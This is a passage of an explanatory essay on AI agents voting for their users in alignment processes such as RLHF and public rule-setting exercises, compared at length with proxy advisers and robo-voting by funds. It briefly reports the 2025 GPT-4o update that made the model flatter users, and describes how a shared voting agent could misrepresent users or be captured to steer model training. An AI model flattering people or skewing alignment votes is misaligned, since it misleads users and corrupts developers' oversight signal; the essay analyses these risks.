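# Risks of AI Agents Voting for Their Users in AI Alignment

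## What it means for an AI agent to vote in an alignment process

AI alignment is the effort to make AI models behave as people want them to. As part of this effort, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect judgements from paid raters, ordinary users and invited members of the public, and use them to decide how a model should behave. Any such procedure is an alignment process. Each judgement collected is a preference vote, which may be a rating, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no to a proposed rule.

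People have so far cast these votes themselves. That could change as more of them use AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as booking travel or writing software. A voting agent is an AI system that casts votes in the name of one user. If enough people handed their preference votes to such agents, AI models would help choose how later AI models behave. How much this would matter depends on how developers use the votes.

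### From a judgement to a trained model

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. The developer then collects people's choices between answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of a longer training process, but it is the main method for the part that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

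Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | q) = σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Under this formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B for a given prompt q depends only on how far A's score r exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer one with caveats. The best-fitting lead for the blunt answer is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the reward model keeps nothing else about the disagreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same split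 to show how averaging overrides a minority, producing a model that leans towards directness and serves the 40 badly. This matters more at scale, since a few thousand people's judgements can shape a model that billions use.

Pooling many people's comparisons amounts to using a voting rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it does not recover a neutral "human preference". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies the rule as closely related to the Borda count, an 18th-century method that scores each option by how well it does against a randomly drawn alternative. Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that fewer people strongly want.

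*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of the formula's assumptions. Preferences must be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture everything that makes an answer good. Only the difference between two answers' scores can matter. Each comparison must be independent of the others and unaffected by who made it. Human raters already violate these assumptions often. Voting agents would make independence especially hard to satisfy, because a thousand agents built on one model would in some respects be like one rater voting a thousand times.

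A paired comparison also does not record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether they were judging for themselves or for the public, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. They analysed 1,500 people's own descriptions, from 75 countries, of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that close to half of them asked for (49%), and they meant different things by it: some wanted cited sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Even an agent with perfect information about its user's reasons could submit only a choice of answer in a paired comparison.

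Everyday feedback is a less formal way for users to influence alignment. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal holding such behaviour in check. The company began to withdraw the update within days. Users' ratings had probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering for a while, although nobody had asked those users whether it should flatter people.

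### Public votes on a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public about the rules directly. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The team then merged duplicates, kept those that passed a threshold of agreement in both opinion groups Polis had detected, and rewrote them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X". A grader model used those instructions to choose the better answer in each pair, and the team trained a new model on its choices.

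The later paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the result as, to its authors' knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those written by Anthropic's staff. The model trained on the public's principles showed less stereotype bias on nine social dimensions than the model trained on the staff's, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made many decisions along the way. For instance, it limited participation to people with some familiarity with generative AI because pilot participants without it had submitted off-topic statements.

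In 2025, OpenAI tried a different design with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares those rankings with the rankings of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The votes were advisory, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

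The 2026 successors have moved towards reasons and conversation. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria, covering 986 prompts, that OpenAI's participants had rated from −10 to +10 or written themselves. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals chose the answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% for chance. A crowd's values are evidently only a limited guide to what one of its members will choose.

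Anthropic has not held another public vote on Claude's rules like its 2023 experiment. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributions. The company has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These discussions might inform later versions, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. Several other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, joined a forum in November 2025 where 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, announces a larger round for 2026.

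### Where an agent could enter

An agent could take part at each of these points. It could compare two answers and choose the one its user would prefer. It could give a thumbs up or down after each conversation, including conversations its user never read. In a public exercise, it could vote on all 275 statements, rank answers to every prompt, or write criteria in its user's name.

No developer has publicly said that it accepts votes cast by users' AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited people, and their published methods don't provide for a participant's agent. As of December 2026, agent voting in alignment processes is therefore mostly a future issue. Some agents could already be voting unnoticed, however, because a click on a rating page doesn't by itself show whether a person or a browser agent made it.

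These processes already use AI judgements. Anthropic's grader model chose between answers, and OpenAI had a reasoning model search for disagreements and propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI worried that a process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough. Those models acted for the developer, whereas a voting agent would be presented as representing someone outside the company, and its votes would carry the same authority as that person's own.

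### Four degrees of delegation

People use the phrase "AI voting" for quite different arrangements. In a ballot on whether a chatbot should volunteer criticism of a user's writing, for example, an agent might inform its user by explaining the proposal and the arguments around it, and leave the decision to the user. It might also recommend a vote, saying that the user would probably want to vote no, judging by past conversations, but the user still fills in the ballot. An agent that votes subject to approval fills in the ballot and submits it once the user confirms. An agent that votes alone submits the ballot without asking, and the user may or may not look at a log afterwards.

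The last two arrangements resemble the "approver" and "observer" roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. It notes that users in the approver role may disengage and approve things without looking. Someone who confirms 275 votes with one tap has effectively let the agent vote alone, even if the settings label this as user approval.

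People nonetheless tend to ask for the power to approve what an agent does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about everyday and work tasks, and their written answers favoured letting AI do much of the work while a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Participants in the Stanford forum were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards such as approval before an action became final. Neither group was considering ballots. A wrong vote among thousands has no visible consequence for the person in whose name it was cast, unlike a wrong purchase, which appears on their bank statement.

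Outside alignment processes, AI agents can already vote without their users present. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents deliberate for human users, who need not be present. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses theoretical work on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In that work, artificial delegates learn how participants vote and stand in for them when they are absent.

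These systems differ from synthetic respondents, which represent no actual person. Researchers create synthetic respondents by giving a model a description and asking it to answer in character. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), for example, a model reads a written voter profile and answers yes or no to a policy proposal. The model also gives its own view without a profile. That answer is close to the model default, which is the answer a model tends to give when what it knows about its user does not settle the question. A synthetic respondent can be unrealistic, but only a voting agent can misrepresent a particular person. An agent's fidelity, meaning how often it votes as its user would have, measures how well it avoids this.

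### The argument for voting agents

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make the general case for agents that vote for their users in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Citizens don't have the time to vote every day or the patience to read several dense pages on each question. An agent that had learned a person's views could do the reading, and ask its user only when past behaviour left the answer unclear. It could also guess the user's answers and check them with the user, so that both learned how far to trust its guesses. Ballots could then be more frequent and more detailed than a yes or no. Because poorer and less motivated people vote less often, equal access to such agents might make participation more equal.

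The argument applies fairly well to alignment, where participation is so low. The average participant in Anthropic's exercise voted on about one statement for every eight on the moderated list, and everyone else who would later use a chatbot had no vote. Some of the public seems receptive to delegating decisions to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants in a series of international consultations agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. However, this compares AI with local politicians, so it is little evidence of whether participants would trust an agent to vote for them.

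Schneier and Sanders raise several objections themselves. An agent might misunderstand its user, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Their deepest worry is that people form political views partly by discussing and arguing, so an agent that spares them the argument may also keep them from forming a view. This seems a serious problem for questions about AI behaviour, because many people have no settled opinion on them for an agent to learn. If the agent fills that gap with its model's default, more people are counted as voting, but this adds no information about what the public thinks. The case for voting agents therefore depends heavily on how faithfully they represent their users, which researchers have begun to measure.

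### Influence, accuracy and three ways to lose them

A person's influence is how much the result would change if their votes changed. Standard reward-model training counts each comparison, regardless of who made it. If one user rates two answers a week and another user's agent rates two hundred, the second user supplies a hundred times as much training data, although both may think they have an equal say.

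Accuracy is how closely the collected votes match what the people concerned would have judged or, where a question has a right answer, how closely they match that answer. An agent that looks up a drug dose may judge two medical answers better than its tired user would, but it can learn only from the user whether the answer should sound warm or brisk. Users may also distort what they tell their agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who reveal their preferences to an AI representative strategically. If someone overstates a view to pull a group average toward it, even an obedient agent will report something false.

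Herding happens when many separate votes move together because they rest on the same source. Suppose 1,000 users have agents that run on the same model. Few of the users have said how long they like answers to be, so most of the agents fall back on the same default and vote for the longer answer. Even a mild correlation between votes can greatly reduce the information they carry. By a standard result in statistics, n votes with a correlation of ρ between every pair carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. For 1,000 votes with a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent votes.

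Capture occurs when an outside party deliberately steers many votes by influencing the few advisers, delegates or models behind them, whereas herding can happen without anyone intending it. A company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products could pay the maker of a popular voting agent, or plant articles where agents look for background before a ballot. Anyone who contributes votes has some room to act strategically. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors who understand how RLHF aggregates their labels can shape the outcome by how they label and which comparisons they supply. By influencing a shared agent, one person could do the same through thousands of other people's accounts.

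An accountability failure is a wrong vote that nobody notices, takes responsibility for or can undo. Suppose a user complains about one bad piece of medical advice, and their agent mistakes this for a general view and votes that chatbots should refuse medical questions. The user never opens the log, the agent's maker denies responsibility because the user gave the agent permission, and the developer has already trained on the vote. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made its model flatter users because the fault was visible in the model's behaviour and the company still had the previous version. A misrepresented user could neither see the error nor have it reversed unless someone had kept a record linking the vote to its source.

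### Why earlier delegated votes are evidence

People delegated their votes long before AI agents existed. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies and often follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote those shares. Some political parties and online organisations have used liquid democracy, in which each member can vote directly or give their vote to any other member, and can take it back. In both cases, voters have little time to study any one question and little to gain from doing so, so a few advisers or delegates do the reading. The tally doesn't show which votes were considered and which were copied. Voting agents would work under similar conditions. Years of records from the older systems show whom people chose, how often they overrode the advice, and what happened when the adviser was wrong.

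*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats liquid democracy as a natural model for delegation to AI. It warns that the concentration of votes already seen among human delegates in blockchain organisations could get worse if one capable agent gathered votes from many users. The concentration might also be harder to see, because 10,000 personal agents built on the same model would look like 10,000 voters, whereas a single human delegate holding 10,000 votes is easy to spot.

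The comparison with proxy advisers also has other limits. Shareholders broadly agree that they want a good return, so an adviser can serve thousands of them with one recommendation, but people disagree about how an AI model should behave because their values differ. A personal agent can ask its user about those values, which no proxy adviser could afford to do for every small investor. Records of human delegation are therefore more useful for predicting what people do once they can hand over a vote, and what outsiders do when votes become concentrated. They are less useful for predicting how faithfully an agent will copy the person it votes for, which requires trials of the agents themselves.

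## Two advisory firms and the votes of institutional investors

At a company's annual meeting, shareholders elect directors and vote on executives' pay and on proposals from other shareholders. Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds, which invest other people's money, own 70% of the shares in US public companies and vote 91% of them, according to 2017 figures in *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Individual investors own the other 30% and vote only 29% of theirs. At those rates, institutions cast about 88% of all votes.

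A large fund receives many of its thousands of ballots within a few months, and studying each one is rarely worth the expense. For example, a fund that owns 0.1% of a company might consider spending $20,000 on research that would get one vote right and make the company $10 million more valuable. The fund's share of that gain would be only $10,000, so it would lose money on the research even though shareholders as a whole would gain far more than it cost. The fund would do better to buy the research from a firm that can sell the same report to hundreds of other investors. Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has also required mutual funds to vote in their clients' best interests, which added to the demand for advice.

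### What ISS and Glass Lewis sell

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) is the largest proxy adviser. It has more than 1,500 institutional clients, who vote at about 50,000 meetings worldwide, according to *Creating controversy in proxy voting advice* (2026). Its main rival, Glass Lewis, says it serves more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds, as Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*.

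Each adviser publishes guidelines on matters such as pay and board independence. Its analysts apply these to a company and, a few weeks before the meeting, send clients a report that recommends a vote on each item and gives reasons. Only subscribers get the report, but the media or the side it favours often publicises the recommendation. Clients then decide how to vote. Some have their own research departments and use the report as one source among several, while others rely on it heavily. ISS also sells a vote-casting service, so one firm can write the policy, apply it to a company and submit the ballot.

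The two firms have very few competitors. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) puts ISS's share of the market at 61% and Glass Lewis's at 36%. The US Justice Department said in August 2026 that the two still control more than 90%. Research is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which favours large firms and also means that a mistake in one report can reach hundreds of voters at once.

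### The gap between backed and opposed proposals

Researchers often look for an adviser's influence in say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders approve or reject what a company pays its top executives. Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026) found that pay proposals ISS opposed at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026 got 28 percentage points less support on average than those it backed. The gap was 26 points in 2025 and 33 in 2023. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) looked at the Russell 3000, a much broader index, and found average support of 94.4% for proposals ISS backed and 73.5% for those it opposed, a gap of about 21 points.

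Many investors would dislike the pay plans that ISS opposes even without its advice, because ISS opposes a plan for a reason, such as a large rise in pay after a bad year. The figures therefore do not show that ISS moved 21% or 28% of the votes. Suppose 6% of votes go against a typical plan, and 20% would go against a bad one on the voters' own judgement. If ISS opposes only the bad plans and turns another 14% of the votes against them, the gap between bad and typical plans is 28 points, but ISS caused only half of it. ISS made a similar argument to European regulators in 2012, saying that it and investors often agree because they share the same principles.

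The gap can also change from year to year when ISS's influence does not, because ISS changes which proposals it opposes. Teneo's figures show signs of this:

| Type of proposal | ISS's position, 2025 and 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | Opposed 9.2%, then 8.3% | 26 points, then 28 |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | Backed 15%, then 13% | 18 points, then 24 |
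| Shareholder proposals on governance | Backed 55%, then 66% | 35 points, then 23 |
| Directors without a rival candidate | Opposed 2.5%, then 3.0% | 13.3 points, then 12.6 |

The gap widened where ISS opposed management less often and narrowed where it did so more often. Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. A simpler explanation is that an adviser that objects less often objects mainly to the worst cases, which would have lost more votes anyway. The governance figures also reflect a change in what was on the ballot. Proposals for an independent board chair rose from 19 to 61, and none has won a majority in recent years.

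Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same season. They think recommendations have become less decisive as investors rely more on their own analysis. Average gaps cannot settle this disagreement because they don't show how investors would have voted on the same proposal if the advice had been different.

### Companies on either side of a cutoff

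The ideal experiment would assign ISS's recommendations at random. ISS's rules for 2010 and 2011 came fairly close to this for some companies, and Malenko and Shen (2018) used those rules in a study they published in 2016 and later sent to the SEC.

In those years, ISS began its review of a pay plan by looking at the company's total shareholder return, which combines the change in its share price with its dividends. It compared the company's one-year and three-year returns with the medians for its industry. If both were below the median, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Otherwise the company was likely to get a favourable recommendation without much analysis. The rule depends on a single number:

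M = max(R₁ − m₁, R₃ − m₃)

Here R₁ and R₃ are the company's one-year and three-year returns, and m₁ and m₃ are the industry medians. A company with M below zero was examined more closely.

Companies just above and just below zero should be similar, because nobody can control a share price precisely enough to choose which side of the median it falls on, and the median depends on every other company in the industry. Any sudden difference in their votes should therefore come from ISS. Economists call this method a regression-discontinuity design.

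Just below the cutoff, the chance of a negative recommendation jumped from about 10% to 25%. Support for the pay plans dropped by about 4 points. This drop is an average over all the companies just below the line, although the cutoff changed the recommendation for only about 15 in every 100 of them. Dividing one jump by the other gives the effect of a negative recommendation on a company that received one because of the cutoff:

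effect = drop in support / rise in the chance of a negative recommendation = 4.2 / 0.146 ≈ 29 points

This estimate adjusts for year and industry. Without the adjustment it is about 25 points, which Malenko and Shen report as their main result. They conclude that ISS moved about a quarter of the votes. Earlier estimates ranged from roughly 6 to 25 points.

Malenko and Shen also checked whether investors were reacting to the cutoff itself rather than to ISS's recommendations. If so, votes should have jumped at the same point in 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, and in director elections at the same companies, where ISS never used it. Votes didn't jump in either case. Glass Lewis's recommendations didn't change at the cutoff either, so the effect seems to come from ISS alone.

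The design is convincing, but the estimate is imprecise. The full sample has 2,020 pay votes, but only 403 were close enough to the cutoff to be used in the main calculation. The standard error is about 11 points, so a conventional 95% range runs from about 3 to 47 points. Even that range may be too narrow, because the jump in recommendations among these 403 cases is weaker than statisticians usually require. In wider samples the jump is strong enough, and the estimates are between 21 and 29 points. A large effect is therefore likely, but the study doesn't establish that it is exactly a quarter. The study also covers only pay votes, mostly in 2011, at companies with middling returns.

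A large effect on pay votes matters even though these votes don't bind the company. All 1,764 proposals that ISS backed passed, and 29 of the 256 it opposed failed. Boards often respond if enough shareholders dissent, even when the proposal passes. Malenko and Shen cite earlier research in which more than 70% of US companies with at least 30% of votes against them later changed their pay policies.

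#### What the shareholders seemed to know

In this sample, the raw gap was about 24 points, close to the estimated effect. The study therefore provides no evidence that the raw gap exaggerated ISS's influence, but the estimate's margin of error is wide enough that the gap could have exaggerated it considerably.

If the two figures really are equal, that is surprising, because investors who studied a pay plan carefully should often have reached ISS's verdict independently, which would have made the raw gap larger than ISS's effect. Few investors may have done their own research. Or many may have done so, but what they learned had little to do with ISS's reasons, perhaps because ISS applied general rules while they looked at the particular company.

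A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Shareholders gave equal support to companies that ISS backed after an in-depth review and companies it backed with little scrutiny. Either the in-depth review added little information, or most voters didn't check how carefully ISS had examined a company before backing it.

ISS seemed to have more influence where each investor had less at stake. Its estimated effect was 41 points at companies with dispersed institutional shareholders and 21 points where ownership was concentrated. The difference could be due to chance, but earlier studies also found that smaller investors and those who trade more often follow ISS more closely. Someone voting on a chatbot's rules usually has less at stake than even a small fund, and so has less reason to check what a voting agent proposes.

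### How good advice can make a vote less accurate

Malenko and Malenko's model shows that following an adviser who knows more than the voters can do harm, even when the adviser is honest and all shareholders want the same outcome.

In the model, shareholders have one vote each and decide by majority on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. A shareholder can pay for private research, which is right with probability p. They can also buy the adviser's recommendation, which is right with probability π, or save the money and guess.

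One vote changes the result only when all the others are tied. Without an adviser, research is therefore worth

(p − ½) × the probability that the others are tied

to the shareholder who pays for it, as a share of what the proposal could add to the value of that shareholder's stake. The first term is the improvement over guessing. The second shrinks as the other shareholders become better informed, since they then tend to vote the same way and tie less often. Shareholders keep doing research until its value to them falls to its cost.

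Malenko and Malenko illustrate this with 35 shareholders whose research is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of the proposal's potential value per shareholder. In equilibrium, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research and otherwise guesses. The majority then decides correctly about 79% of the time. The group does better than any one researcher because the researchers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

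An adviser that is right 75% of the time now enters the market. Its advice is better than any shareholder's own research, so shareholders buy it if the price is reasonable. Once the fee falls below about 1.6% of the proposal's potential value, nobody does research any more. When the adviser is wrong, all its clients are wrong, and nobody with independent information is left to outvote them. The majority is now right at most 75% of the time, down from 79% before the adviser arrived.

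If all 35 had done their own research, they would have been right about 97% of the time. But no shareholder has enough reason to do it. A shareholder who does research helps all the others, because its mistakes are independent of theirs, but it pays the whole cost. The fund that owned 0.1% of a company faced the same problem.

#### When advice helps

The most important condition is that the adviser is accurate enough. In the example, if the advice were almost free and everyone followed it, the adviser would have to be right more than 79% of the time to improve the result. The required accuracy rises with how well voters would have decided on their own.

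Advice also helps if voters would otherwise have done no research, because it displaces nothing and a partly informed vote is better than a guess. Many small funds are probably in this position on routine questions. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (2019), the published version of the model, cites a survey in which 55% of institutional investors said that advisers helped them vote in a more informed way.

The price of advice also affects how well investors vote. An adviser with poor information charges little to attract buyers, and too many investors rely on it. An adviser with excellent information charges more than would be best for the company, so too few use it. Lower fees would improve votes when the adviser is well informed but worsen them when it is poorly informed. More competition among advisers could therefore do harm if it mainly made mediocre advice cheaper.

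This theory doesn't show how often ISS is right, which is hard to find out because people rarely agree on whether a pay plan was good for a company.

Voting agents would be like a very cheap adviser. They would displace little independent thought among users who would never have voted, but they could displace the separate judgements of people who now take part in public exercises and read each statement.

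### Who can steer an adviser

Malenko and Malenko deliberately leave conflicts of interest out of their model, but real advisers have them. ISS advises investors on how to vote at companies and also sells consulting to companies. A company might buy consulting in the hope of more favorable voting advice, and ISS might hesitate to recommend votes against a customer. Glass Lewis had a different conflict in 2016, when one of Canada's largest pension funds owned it. A large investor that owns an adviser could have its own interest in how other shareholders vote.

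There is some evidence that such conflicts affect the advice. Malenko and Malenko cite a 2014 paper by Li, which found that ISS had favoured management and that this bias shrank after Glass Lewis entered the market. A second adviser can apparently limit management's influence over the first.

Advisers might also distort their recommendations without outside pressure. Investors want research most when a vote looks close, so an adviser can raise demand by opposing proposals that would otherwise pass easily. University of Michigan News' *Proxy advisers have inherent incentive to create controversy, study shows* describes this argument, which Nadya Malenko developed with colleagues. She stresses that the argument is theoretical and doesn't show that advisers give bad advice.

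#### Pay plans written for the adviser

Companies can win votes by designing their pay plans to match an adviser's published policies, without having to influence the adviser. In *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015), Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal found that a significant number of companies changed their pay plans before the vote to include features that advisers were known to favour. Share prices tended to fall in response, which suggests that investors thought the changes made the companies worse. The Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisory Firms* also reports that companies make governance decisions, especially about share-based pay, to improve their chances of a favourable recommendation.

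The vote gaps don't show this kind of influence. A company that rewrites its plan to suit ISS gets a favourable recommendation and perhaps 94% support, which looks like ordinary approval. The raw gap can therefore overstate ISS's effect on shareholders' votes while missing its effect on the proposals put to them. Malenko and Shen found no sign of such changes among companies just below their cutoff, but those companies could hardly have known in advance which side of it they would be on.

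Developers of AI models could face a similar problem. If many users' agents ran on one known model, someone who wanted an answer to win could tailor it to what that model tends to choose. The votes would then show broad approval from users who might not have liked the answer themselves.

#### Political pressure

Governments can also try to change many votes by putting pressure on a few advisers. By Teneo's count, ISS backed 46% of shareholder proposals on social issues in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. ISS also stopped considering board diversity in its recommendations on US directors, as Ahmadi (2026) notes in *2026 Proxy Season*. Teneo thinks the more selective approach probably reflects the changed political and regulatory climate, including an executive order on proxy advisers that President Trump signed in December 2025. Most of the decline came in the 2025 season, before the order,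 so the order can't explain it, although earlier pressure might. The proposals may also have changed.

Critics of the advisers would call this a correction. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) argues that the advisers' recommendations appear slanted towards what socially responsible investors want, and that such investors are a fairly small share of the total. Whichever view is right, one firm's policy change altered the advice that more than a thousand institutions received.

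### The advisers' replies

Defenders of proxy advisers point out that the advisers' clients are experienced professionals who can ignore the advice or cancel their subscriptions. Nell Minow, an expert on corporate governance, has described hiring an adviser as "a free market decision to pay for outside, objective analysis". This is a good answer to the charge that advisers deceive their clients, but a weaker one to Malenko and Malenko, because in their model every client makes a sensible decision and the group still votes less accurately.

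Another reply is that clients choose their own policies. An investor with strong views on climate change or executive pay can ask for recommendations that reflect them rather than the adviser's standard policy. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024) suggest that research should look beyond the standard recommendations. They argue that customised advice changes how votes combine investors' preferences and how they combine information.

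The reply is persuasive where investors disagree about values. Two funds with different policies can buy advice from ISS and vote on opposite sides, so counting both as followers would exaggerate its power. But custom policies don't necessarily protect clients from factual mistakes. If an adviser misreports how much a chief executive earned, the error can affect recommendations under every policy that uses the figure. Most clients may also keep the standard settings on questions they haven't thought about. A personal voting agent is in effect a custom policy for a single user, so it could have both weaknesses.

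### The market in 2026

On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter to ISS. The department had written that it had no current intention of using antitrust law to stop ISS from operating, on the understanding that ISS would advise only on voting and governance and stay out of companies' business operations. The department now says that ISS's consulting for companies conflicts with that understanding and that the market's concentration raises significant competition concerns.

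The withdrawal has limited legal effect. It is neither an enforcement action nor a finding that ISS broke the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). The department also said that investors raise no competition concern by lawfully following an adviser's recommendation. At least thirteen states have proposed or passed laws that would impose disclosure rules or other duties on the advisers, and Florida filed an antitrust suit against them in November 2025, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026).

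ISS is also in court over an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how its clients voted. It argues that the demand is unconstitutional (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026). A regulator might need such records to learn how closely clients follow the firm's advice. The case shows that a firm that handles votes for many people accumulates a record of their choices that others will want to see. The maker of a popular voting agent would hold a more personal record of its users' choices.

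Ahmadi reports that Glass Lewis has announced it will move away from its single standard voting policy towards customised services. Companies would then have no single Glass Lewis policy to design their pay plans around. Shared errors could also become harder to spot, because outsiders would no longer have a single recommendation to compare with clients' votes. Some large investors are leaving the advisers altogether. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo said in January 2026 that they would rely on their own AI systems instead.

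Glass Lewis completed a merger on 23 September 2026 with Clarity AI, a company that sells sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. The combined firm has more than 900 staff and plans to link investment analysis, sustainability data, governance research and voting on one platform, according to Dina. Its clients may adopt more varied voting policies but rely on one supplier for more of the information behind them.

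## Automatic voting and the legal duty behind it

A fund that buys voting advice can also let the adviser's software cast its votes. Hu and colleagues describe how this works on Glass Lewis's platform in their study of customised advice. The fund first chooses a policy, either the adviser's standard one or one written for the fund. Before each shareholder meeting, the platform fills in the fund's ballot according to that policy. The fund's staff can change any of the choices, but if they do nothing, the platform submits the ballot on a date the fund has set, usually four days before the meeting. This practice, called robo-voting, gives a fund a complete voting record even if its staff never open a ballot.

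### Measuring robo-voting

Public records show how a fund voted but not whether anyone read the ballot first, so the best-known counts are of investors whose votes almost always match an adviser's recommendations. The American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a business policy group, reported in *Robo-Voting Confirmed* (2018) that asset managers with over $5 trillion voted with ISS more than 95% of the time. ACCF (2023) later counted 175 such investors. The group is an interested party because it campaigns against the advisers, which it calls "quasi-regulators of America's public companies".

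Paul Rose, a law professor who has also criticised the advisers, made a similar count for 2020 in the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*. The robo-voting institutions again managed more than $5 trillion. Their number had fallen by about 6% in a year, although 33 institutions had joined them. Most did not adequately tell their investors how they voted.

Frequent agreement with ISS does not prove that a fund votes without paying attention. By Teneo's count, ISS opposed only 3% of directors without a rival candidate in the first half of 2026. A fund that voted for every such director without ever seeing an ISS report would have matched its recommendations 97% of the time. Counting only contested items would exclude that fund from the high-agreement group, but the group would still include a fund that had studied every proposal and shared ISS's principles. A fund may also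 have hired ISS because the two already agreed.

Hu and colleagues had more detailed data, because Glass Lewis gave them records of when each ballot was submitted. The records cover 333 institutions and about 25,000 funds between 2011 and 2017. The researchers counted a ballot as automatic if it arrived on the usual date for automatic submission, and as manual otherwise. About 64% of ballots were automatic and 36% were manual.

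Automatic votes were not all alike, however. About 80% of the funds had a custom policy, and ISS has reported a similar figure for its own clients. The table shows how often automatic ballots matched Glass Lewis's standard advice on every item:

| Meetings | Funds on the standard policy | Funds with a custom policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| With an environmental or social proposal | about 95% | 58.6% |
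| With a governance proposal | about 95% | 62.6% |

The middle column would be 100% if the measure were perfect. It is lower because some staff voted by hand on the day the automatic ballots went in. The right-hand column is more important because a count based on agreement would treat many of these funds as independent voters, even though nobody at those funds had handled the ballots.

Submission dates also don't show whether a manager read the ballot. A manager can read a pre-filled ballot, agree with it and let the software submit it, or click through a manual ballot without reading it. Manual voting seems to reflect some thought, since funds on the standard policy departed from it more often when they voted by hand. But the 64% and $5 trillion figures don't measure how many ballots went unread or how much money investors voted blindly. The 64% also comes from a single adviser's clients,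 many of them small accounts.

### What a custom policy does to attention

Hu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a fund would pay for custom advice. The value a fund gets from supporting a proposal is proportional to

X + βY

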